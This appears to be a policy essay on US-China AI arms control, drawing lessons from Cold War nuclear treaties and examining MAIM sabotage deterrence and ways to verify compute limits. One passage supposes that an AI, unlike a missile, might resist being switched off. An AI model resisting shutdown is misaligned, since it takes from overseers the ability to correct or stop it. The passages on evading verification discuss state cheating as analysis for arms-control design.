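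The locks on nuclear weapons show both the value and the limits of such contacts. A state can easily explain the idea of a lock that opens only with a code without revealing how its own locks work. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) says earlier contacts between experts can be critical for this kind of cooperation, but warns against helping China advance in the process of making its AI safer. Hatz describes a study that found more complex nuclear safety technology required closer technical work and more trust, because each side risked exposing secrets. Many methods for controlling AI are probably more like that complex technology than like the basic idea of a lock.

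### Why the superpowers signed

Historians disagree about why the superpowers wanted these agreements. The older view, which the economist Thomas Schelling helped develop, is that they wanted stability. Neither could win a nuclear war, so both gained from making a surprise attack pointless. But by 1985 Schelling complained that arms control had gone wrong. Negotiators were arguing over numbers of weapons while both countries made their missiles faster and more accurate, which made a surprise attack more plausible.

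Cameron thinks this is less puzzling if stability was only part of the aim. He argues that the superpowers also used arms control to protect their dominance over other countries, which they thought helped prevent war. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere made it much harder for West Germany to develop a bomb, which mattered a great deal to Moscow. Washington and Moscow then worked together on the Non-Proliferation Treaty partly because nuclear weapons would help smaller countries resist them.

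The United States also sought an advantage over the Soviet Union. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told the Senate that the test ban could increase American superiority, because the United States was better at the underground tests the treaty still allowed. Cameron also cites the historian John Maurer, who argues that SALT capped Soviet missile numbers and moved the competition towards technology, where the United States was stronger. Nixon also had political reasons to negotiate. Vietnam had turned many Americans against military spending, and in 1969 his missile defence programme survived in the Senate by one vote.

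Nixon praised the agreements in public for reducing fear on both sides but had doubts about them in private. His private words are better evidence of his motives than his speeches, but he could have sought an advantage and still welcomed a lower risk of war. Cameron's case is weaker for Soviet leaders because much of his evidence concerns American ones. He cites another historian's view that Soviet leaders wanted to turn their growing military power into diplomatic prestige.

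If Cameron is right, Washington and Beijing could reach an agreement on AI out of self-interest. Each might accept limits because they also keep other countries from catching up, or because they leave it free to compete where it is strongest. Other countries would have good reason to be suspicious. Many European governments on both sides of the Cold War resented the superpowers for preserving their dominance at their allies' expense. Washington also had to keep improving its weapons to reassure its allies, and it might face the same demand from Japan or South Korea if it limited its military AI.

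### Talks without an end to rivalry

Rivals can agree to limit weapons without first making peace. On 8 May 1972 Nixon ordered the mining of North Vietnam's harbours, where Soviet ships were unloading supplies. Later that month he signed the SALT agreements and the ABM Treaty in Moscow.

Hostility can still wreck an agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a second SALT treaty in 1979, but after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December, President Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote, and the treaty never came into force. Public humiliation can also do harm. According to ChinaTalk, the political scientist Joslyn Barnhart argues that Khrushchev was ready to improve relations in 1960 until President Eisenhower flaunted American spying after the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 spy plane.

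The superpowers also reached their main limits on long-range weapons only once they were close to parity. Before that, the leader had little to gain from a freeze on equal terms, and the follower would not accept a freeze that kept it behind. The gap between American and Chinese AI is fairly small in months but large in computing power, so Washington and Beijing may not agree on whether they are near parity.

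The writer Robert Wright agrees that the Soviet precedent shows narrow deals are possible without friendly relations, but he doubts such deals will be enough for AI. In Nonzero's *The coming US-China rapprochement*, he thinks safety will require increasingly detailed coordination, supported by close economic and scientific ties that let each country see what the other is doing. The deep nuclear cuts fit his view, since they came when relations were improving. Incident channels and rules for drones could work in the meantime.

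### Where AI differs from nuclear weapons

Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, but private companies build most frontier AI. When Nixon negotiated in 1972, he knew how many missiles he had. A president negotiating about AI today has to rely on companies to learn what their models can do and whether anything has gone wrong. Triolo thinks the incident channel needs reporting laws, and similar laws would help negotiators too.

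AI is also worth much more to civilians than missiles are. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, explain this with the trade-off between "guns" and "butter", or weapons and civilian goods. A country that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on hospitals, but one that gives up advanced AI also gives up medicines, inventions and wealth. Goldstein and Salib therefore call AI disarmament a "nonstarter" and prefer the joint laboratory described earlier.

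The scale of spending supports them. Kissinger and Allison put the annual budget for American nuclear weapons at more than $50 billion. Goldman Sachs projected that five American companies would invest about 15 times as much in AI in 2026. But their argument is strongest against giving up advanced AI altogether. If training of the most capable models were delayed by some months, people could still use existing ones, and a ban on AI in nuclear launch decisions would take nothing away from civilians.

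Deterrence is another difference. By 1972 each superpower could destroy the other even after a surprise attack, and both knew it, so extra missiles added little to their security. Nobody knows whether further gains in AI capability would similarly stop being useful against a rival at some point. If Fearon is right, nuclear deterrence already limits what a lead in AI could achieve, but this would calm the race only if leaders believed it.

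AI also advances much faster than Cold War weapons did. ChinaTalk estimates that a new capability generally took about a decade to reach the battlefield during the Cold War, whereas new AI capabilities arrive every few months. SALT took 30 months to negotiate. If the size of the tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, it would grow roughly 20- to 180-fold in that time. SALT was too slow even for nuclear weapons, since the United States began deploying missiles with several warheads in 1970, while the talks were still going on. Notification duties will stay useful longer than technical limits because they don't depend on how capable the latest model is.

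AI might become dangerous even if nobody wants to use it against anyone. A missile can malfunction, but it won't resist being switched off, as an AI might. This difference weakens the comparison with nuclear weapons, but it may make cooperation easier. A country that fears its own AI has a reason to hold back even if its rival doesn't, which was seldom true of nuclear weapons.

A disaster may help AI negotiations less than people expect. People often say that AI has had no Hiroshima to convince leaders of the danger, but the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich considers that account of nuclear history too simple. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, she writes that the first international nuclear authority took more than a decade after the war to build, and that several leading figures of the early nuclear age believed they could not stop the bomb from spreading.

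### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a version of nuclear deterrence for AI called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after "mutual assured destruction". Each state would watch its rivals' AI projects. If one of them seemed close to gaining superintelligence and the power to dominate, the others would sabotage it, first with cyberattacks and then, if necessary, by attacking power supplies or data centres. No state would try to gain that power, because each would expect to be sabotaged.

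The main objection to MAIM is that sabotage could start the war it is meant to prevent. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone can see. Under MAIM, a government would have to attack a nuclear-armed rival in peacetime, based on a guess about how close the rival's computer scientists were to a breakthrough. Goldstein and Salib note that people strongly disagree about whether a state could disable a rival's AI without starting a full-scale war.

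The risk of war a government would accept to sabotage a rival's AI project depends on what it fears. Suppose, as an invented example, that it counts falling behind as a loss of 30 points and war as a loss of 1,000, and that sabotage has an even chance of keeping it from falling behind. Sabotage is then worth 15 points before counting the risk of war, so it makes sense only if that risk is below 1.5 per cent. But suppose the government also thinks there is an even chance that the rival's project would cause a disaster as bad as the war. Sabotage is then worth another 250 points, and the government might accept a risk of war of about 26 per cent. So the threat of sabotage is most believable when it comes from a very frightened government, and the rival may not know how frightened that government is.

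In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller asks how to prevent attacks on AI projects. He doubts that threatening to damage the attacker's own AI in return would be enough. A state that is losing the race might accept that exchange because it would lose less than the leader. The leader would then have to threaten something worse, which makes escalation more likely. And if the sabotage looked like an accident, the leader might not know whom to punish.

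MAIM also requires each country to leave its AI projects open to attack. Mueller points out that a country can't both protect its projects as well as possible and reassure rivals by leaving them vulnerable. American projects are spread across many sites and belong to private companies, which want to protect them from thieves and hackers. Moscow and Washington, by contrast, couldn't avoid being vulnerable to nuclear attack, mainly because missile defence is so difficult.

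### Arms control, or something smaller

Despite the differences, Kissinger and Allison wanted American and Chinese leaders to talk privately about AI arms control. They proposed an advisory group of scientists from both countries and eventually an international agency. They reasoned that even deadly rivals had discovered "islands of shared interests". In *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, an April 2026 essay in Foreign Affairs, Christina Knight and Scott Singer made the more practical argument that neither country benefits from a race in which its rival's models are unsafe, because someone in Dalian, Dallas or Delhi could use AI to design a dangerous pathogen or attack a hospital network.

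Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the RAND collection, think traditional arms control is a poor fit for AI. They say AI is in a "dead zone", where military and civilian uses look almost the same and the technology runs through the whole economy. Inspectors can visit a nuclear power station without learning much about a country's tanks or aircraft. To check what an AI model is for, they might need its code, its training data and details of how the armed forces use it, which would expose the host's military and commercial secrets to a rival.

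This is a strong objection to limits on how states may use AI models, but it hardly applies to hotlines, drone rules or incident warnings, which don't require access to models. So the two camps disagree less than they seem to. For the near future, Kissinger and Allison mostly proposed talks, and MacCarthy and Schonander, who don't want an arms control deal, also recommend talks about shared technical risks.

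Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" that makes military AI easier to recognise, for example with special hardware or watermarks. Companies might join to win government contracts or to keep access to important markets. Röhrlich's history gives the idea some support, because nuclear technology also had no built-in line between peaceful and military uses. Governments negotiated one, and most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were about where it lay. But a state that wanted to hide a weapon could leave off the watermark.

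Wan and colleagues suggest negotiating without the great powers. Governments frustrated by the consensus rule in Geneva negotiated a ban on cluster munitions by setting a deadline and allowing votes. Eventually 111 states joined, but not the United States, Russia or China. The same approach might discourage smaller countries from buying autonomous weapons, but it would do little about frontier AI, because companies in the United States and China build most of it.

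### Careful and loose comparisons

Hatz finds that comparing AI with nuclear weapons can be useful even where the technologies differ. People can borrow precise ideas from it, such as deterrence and stability, and avoid repeating plans that failed. The comparison also makes radical proposals easier to discuss, because officials in 1946 seriously considered giving up their bombs.

The weakest uses of the nuclear analogy treat a nuclear institution as a template. People who call for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, often overlook the agency's trouble with enforcement and the difference between uranium and software. The phrase "Manhattan Project for AI" is an even looser analogy, because that project had one government customer and a wartime deadline, whereas American AI companies compete with one another and sell to the public.

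The Manhattan Project is more useful as a warning that secrets leak. A study by the philosopher Toby Ord, included in Hatz's review, describes how Soviet spies got information out of the project despite tight security. Ord concludes that AI developers can't safely put off safety work until just before they build very powerful systems, because the key ideas would leak and rivals would be close behind. This also counts against Amodei's plan to use part of a national lead to work on safety, since the lead may be shorter than it looks.

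## Whether rivals could check that an AI agreement is kept

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the Americans wanted seven. Seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site, where they could also spy. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, and that neither came from seismology.

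The two sides never agreed on a number. The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. It did not ban underground tests, which both countries continued for decades.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went much further. It banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and each country's inspectors watched the other destroy its missiles, nearly 2,700 in all. Because the treaty banned the whole class, finding a single banned missile after the deadline for destroying them would have proved a violation, whereas a numerical limit would have required inspectors to count every missile.

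The banned Soviet SS-20 missile looked just like the legal SS-25 from the outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons coming from their warheads. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one, so a simple reading could identify the missile without revealing how the warheads worked.

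The INF inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, Russia denied it, and the treaty collapsed in 2019. American intelligence had found the missile without inspectors, but Russia kept it despite five years of complaints.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then built a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in an organisation that officially made civilian medicines. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the Soviet government blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

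Inspections might not have exposed the programme either, because the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the talks failed in 2001, partly because of fears that inspections would expose commercial secrets. Wan and colleagues found that nearly 40 per cent of 128 arms control agreements signed between 1817 and 2021 had no oversight.

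### What there is to check in AI

Daley places AI somewhere between missiles and biology in how easily limits can be checked. A large data center is as hard to hide as a missile silo, but like a fermenter it can be used for both permitted and forbidden work. A limit on the computing power used to train a model would probably be the easiest AI limit to check. Inspectors would have to find out whether owners were using known data centers as they claimed, and whether any others existed.

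| Method | What it could detect | What it would miss | Secrets at risk | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Chips missing from declared sites | Undeclared chips, and what any chip is doing | How much computing power a state has, and where | Possible now, with access |
| Reports of large training runs, with technical checks | False reports from known data centers | Runs at hidden sites | Model designs, code and training data | Reports possible now; reliable checks need years of research |
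| Inspectors in data centers | Extra chips, suspicious wiring, machines running when they should be off | Hidden sites, and most of what software does | Customers, site layout, military work | Possible now, with access |
| Intelligence gathering | Large hidden sites, unusual purchases | Small or well-disguised sites | Anything the agency picks up, and its own methods | In use now |
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects of any size | Projects with few, loyal staff | Whatever the person reveals | Could start now |

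### Counting chips

Inspectors could count the chips in a data center and install cameras to check that none are removed. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider this method ready to use if governments allow access. Tracking new chips is also fairly practical because their production depends on a few companies. TSMC makes almost all the most advanced ones, three companies make the special memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns.

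Existing chips are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think other records could account for much of the rest, but that perhaps a million would remain untraced. That is enough for ten hidden data centers with 100,000 chips each. An inspector who knows which company owns a chip may also still not know where it is.

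Chips could report their locations by measuring how long a signal takes to reach servers in known places. But anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location. Chips also give off no radiation, so customs officers can't scan for them as they might for plutonium.

Tracking also depends on China's cooperation. Koopmanschap and Barten's plan would halt production at any factory that inspectors could not monitor. China, which has spent years trying to become independent of foreign suppliers, would have to open its chip factories to foreigners or close them.

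### Finding hidden data centers

A data center with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts of electricity and needs cooling equipment that looks unusually large for the building. One with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. In one researcher's test, a program for spotting data centers in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a government trying to hide a site would also make it harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

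How easily inspectors could check a limit on AI training depends on how strict it is. Four published proposals would ban training runs above some total number of arithmetic operations, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. If each H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 1,000 of them could reach the lowest limit in about 29 days. Reaching the highest would take 10,000 chips about eight years, or 100,000 chips about nine and a half months. Inspectors could therefore check the loosest limit fairly well with today's methods, but a state could break the strictest one in a building that looks like a supermarket.

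### Checking what the chips are doing

An inspector can see that a chip is switched on but not what it is computing. Checking the cables between chips is a partial solution, because chips that train a large model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions send out very little. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data center into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with only slow connections between groups. The groups could still serve customers but could not efficiently train a large model together, and inspectors could check the connections without seeing any code.

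Checking a permitted training run is more complicated. The developer would declare the code, data and computing time it had used. Inspectors would repeat random parts of the run on other machines and see whether the results matched. They would also add up the declared work to check that no large block of computing time was missing. The two countries would need a data center for these checks that both trusted not to leak their secrets, and building one would be a big project.

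Other methods would add devices to the machines. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a box that records the data entering and leaving a cluster, so that inspectors can later compare the record with what the developer declared. The box is so far only a schematic design. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that cryptographic proofs of training and tamper-proof processors attached to chips still need research. Nobody has built a prototype of a system that would require several governments to approve a training run with their own digital keys.

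Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are more hopeful about combining methods. They describe six largely independent ways to check compliance: security features inside chips, devices on network cables, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. They could think of a plausible solution to every technical problem they found, but they expect that states could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Their paper had not gone through formal peer review.

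If all this fails, inspectors can switch the machines off. Checking that a machine is off is much easier than checking what it is doing, but a shutdown is expensive because the same machines may be serving millions of customers.

### People who know

People working on a secret AI project might reveal it, just as Pasechnik revealed what satellites could not. Scher and colleagues point out that a data center needs equipment suppliers and air-conditioning technicians as well as AI researchers. Governments could reward whistleblowers and give them and their families asylum. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), the US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays people who report financial crimes 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

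Whistleblowers could help check an AI agreement sooner than other methods, because they need no new technology. But Vladimir Pasechnik, a Soviet bioweapons scientist, defected 17 years after the Biological Weapons Convention was signed, and AI moves much faster than that. An authoritarian government can also threaten whistleblowers' relatives. And as AI systems do more of the research, fewer people will need to know about a secret project, which leaves fewer who could report it.

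Inspectors could follow up a tip by demanding to see a suspicious site. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets them visit any site in a member state at short notice, and the host has no right to refuse. No member has requested such a visit, so we don't know whether a government would dare to request one in a great power, or whether the host would let the inspectors in.

### Why limits on computing power wear out

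Better algorithms reduce the number of chips a hidden project needs. If, as assumed earlier, the computing power needed for a given capability halves every year, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 10,000 in a little over three years and 1,000 in under seven. A project that would be difficult to hide today could by then fit in an ordinary commercial building.

Better chips have a similar effect, because fewer of them can do the same work. Developers are also learning to train one model across many small sites. Daley notes that some models gain new abilities by computing for longer when they answer a question, which a limit on training doesn't cover. Each time governments lowered the limit to keep up, compliance would become harder to check.

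They could try to slow this down by restricting research into better algorithms. However, Scher cites a finding that about half of the innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. He knows of no way to find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers would eventually need a bigger test that somebody might notice. A ban would also deter most law-abiding people. Scher guesses that it would cut research on frontier AI to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level, though he calls this speculative.

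A limit on computing power could still be useful for a few years, particularly if researchers used the time to make AI safer, but it is a poor basis for a permanent ban.

### Why human control is hard to inspect

Bessent reported from Shenzhen an understanding that humans should be involved in major military decisions. This is far harder to check than a limit on training. A program that recommends a target and waits for approval may be almost identical to one that orders the attack. A state could keep people in charge in every exercise an inspector saw, then change a setting once a war began. Records of real decisions would be better evidence, but they would also reveal how the state's forces planned to fight. Fujimoto and Benz say that AI has no equivalent of the neutron test for missiles.

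Even an honest record may not show whether a person or an AI made a decision. In February 2026 an American missile destroyed an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and Iranian authorities recorded 168 deaths. Wan and colleagues cite an investigation that found the Pentagon's AI targeting system had probably used old data listing the school as a military compound. They describe people deferring to the system, but if someone approved the strike, it might still have complied with a rule requiring human involvement.

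A narrower promise not to let AI launch nuclear weapons would be easier to believe, although no easier to check. Most leaders don't want a machine to start a nuclear war, so they have their own reasons to keep the promise, unless they fear that without AI they would be too slow to fire back.

### How much checking is enough

No system will catch every violation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that all the checks together have a 30 per cent chance of catching a violation in any quarter, and so a 70 per cent chance of missing it. They would miss a violation that lasts a year with probability 0.7⁴, or 24 per cent, and one that lasts six months with probability 0.7², or 49 per cent.

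Whether this would deter a state depends on what it could gain. A six-month violation is worth the risk if the gain from success is slightly larger than the loss from getting caught. A year-long violation is worth it only if the gain is more than three times the loss. A state that believes success would let it dominate its rivals may accept either risk.

American officials defended the INF Treaty as meeting a standard they called "effective" verification. In 1988 Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Reagan, explained it to the Senate as the ability to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit of it. Under this standard, inspectors could miss a few hidden missiles that would make no difference in a war. But catching an illegal AI model after its developers have trained and copied it may be too late.

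Suppose the other government needs three months to respond. In the example, a discovery in the last three months of the violation would be too late, so the chance of catching a violation in time is only 30 per cent if it lasts six months and 66 per cent if it lasts a year. Adding a second set of checks, equally good and independent of the first, would raise these figures to 51 and 88 per cent. Satellites and electricity records are not independent in this way, because both tend to miss small sites, which a whistleblower might notice.

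More checks can also mean more false alarms. If the checks had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly suggesting a violation each quarter, an honest state would have about a 19 per cent chance of being falsely accused within a year. It might then have to reveal secrets to clear its name.

How much risk to accept is partly a political choice. During the debates over a nuclear test ban, opponents pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was true, but supporters replied that such a test would be difficult to carry out and likely to be discovered. Daley expects similar arguments about AI, with opponents treating every conceivable way of cheating as proof that nobody can check an agreement. In a stag hunt, though, a state needs only sufficient confidence, rather than certainty, that its rival will cooperate.

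### Would China cheat?

Dodge and Hochberg believe that China wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat. They also think inspections are hopeless, since the same model can write a legal brief and help with a phishing campaign, and inspectors would see no change in the inventory. This is a good reason to doubt promises about how people will use AI, but a weaker reason to doubt limits on training, which inspectors could check before the model existed.

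The historical record partly supports Dodge and Hochberg. Their Versailles example is weak because, as they say, other governments knew about Germany's violations but lacked the will to act. The Soviet biological weapons programme is a better example because a great power signed a treaty and hid a huge violation for years. An AI treaty would let inspectors into Chinese sites that American customs officers can't access today, but a government that wanted a secret data center could use the smugglers who already evade American chip controls.

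One reply is to start with agreements that need little checking, such as a channel for reporting AI incidents. If China kept quiet about an accident, the United States would be no worse off than without the channel. Both governments may still struggle to use it honestly. In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, Lee and Hedlin write that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The main federal agency for testing AI has a budget of only $15 million a year. China has stricter rules but splits enforcement among several agencies.

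Another reply is that distrust is a reason for inspections, as long as both countries have to accept them. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written partly by Chinese scholars, argues that verification could give each country more confidence that the other was keeping its commitments. The Chinese scholars' involvement shows that some experts in China take the idea seriously, but it doesn't show that Beijing would let inspectors in.

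Equal inspections would be riskier for the United States than for China, because American companies are ahead and have more to lose if an inspector learns how they train their models. This seems to me a stronger American objection than cheating, because it would apply even if China kept every promise. Daley describes how this problem can become a cycle. A government that fears spying gives inspectors less access, which leaves its rival less sure that the agreement is being kept, and the rival then asks for more access.

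China has reasons of its own to distrust the United States. Washington left the treaty on missile defence in 2002 and the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, although inspectors had reported that Iran was complying. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in chips it sold to China, which the company denied installing. Beijing is therefore unlikely to trust checks built into American chips. Baker and colleagues suggest separate devices that both sides could examine before attaching them to the machines.

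### Tests that would help settle it

Governments could replace much of this guesswork with experiments, and they don't need a treaty to begin. For example, the United States could hide clusters of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 chips on its own territory or an ally's, and ask a separate team to find them using satellites, electricity records and tips. China could do the same at home. The results would replace the invented 30 per cent with a measured figure.

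The two countries could also test chip counting at one data center each, on older machines that do no military work. Inspectors would install cameras and return six months later, and in the meantime the host would secretly try to remove or swap some of the chips. A data center in Malaysia that rents American chips to Chinese companies might be a good place to start. Washington wants to know what those companies are doing there, and Beijing wants them to keep their access, so both would benefit.

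Testing the checks on training runs would be harder. A company could train several small models and lie about some of them, and inspectors would try to identify the false reports. Another team would see how many of the company's secrets it could reconstruct from the information the inspectors collected. Researchers have already measured such leaks in six limited tasks, according to Daley, but that doesn't show whether the methods would withstand a determined government.

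Scientists from many countries spent two decades developing and testing ways to detect nuclear explosions before governments agreed on a comprehensive test ban in 1996. AI researchers can't take that long, but they could run short trials of searching for hidden computing sites and revise their methods after each one. If searchers reliably found sites of 10,000 chips within a few months, governments could check a training limit of 10²⁷ operations with some confidence, since any smaller site would need more than eight years to exceed it with today's chips. If searchers kept missing sites of 100,000 chips, it would be too early to promise any limit on training.
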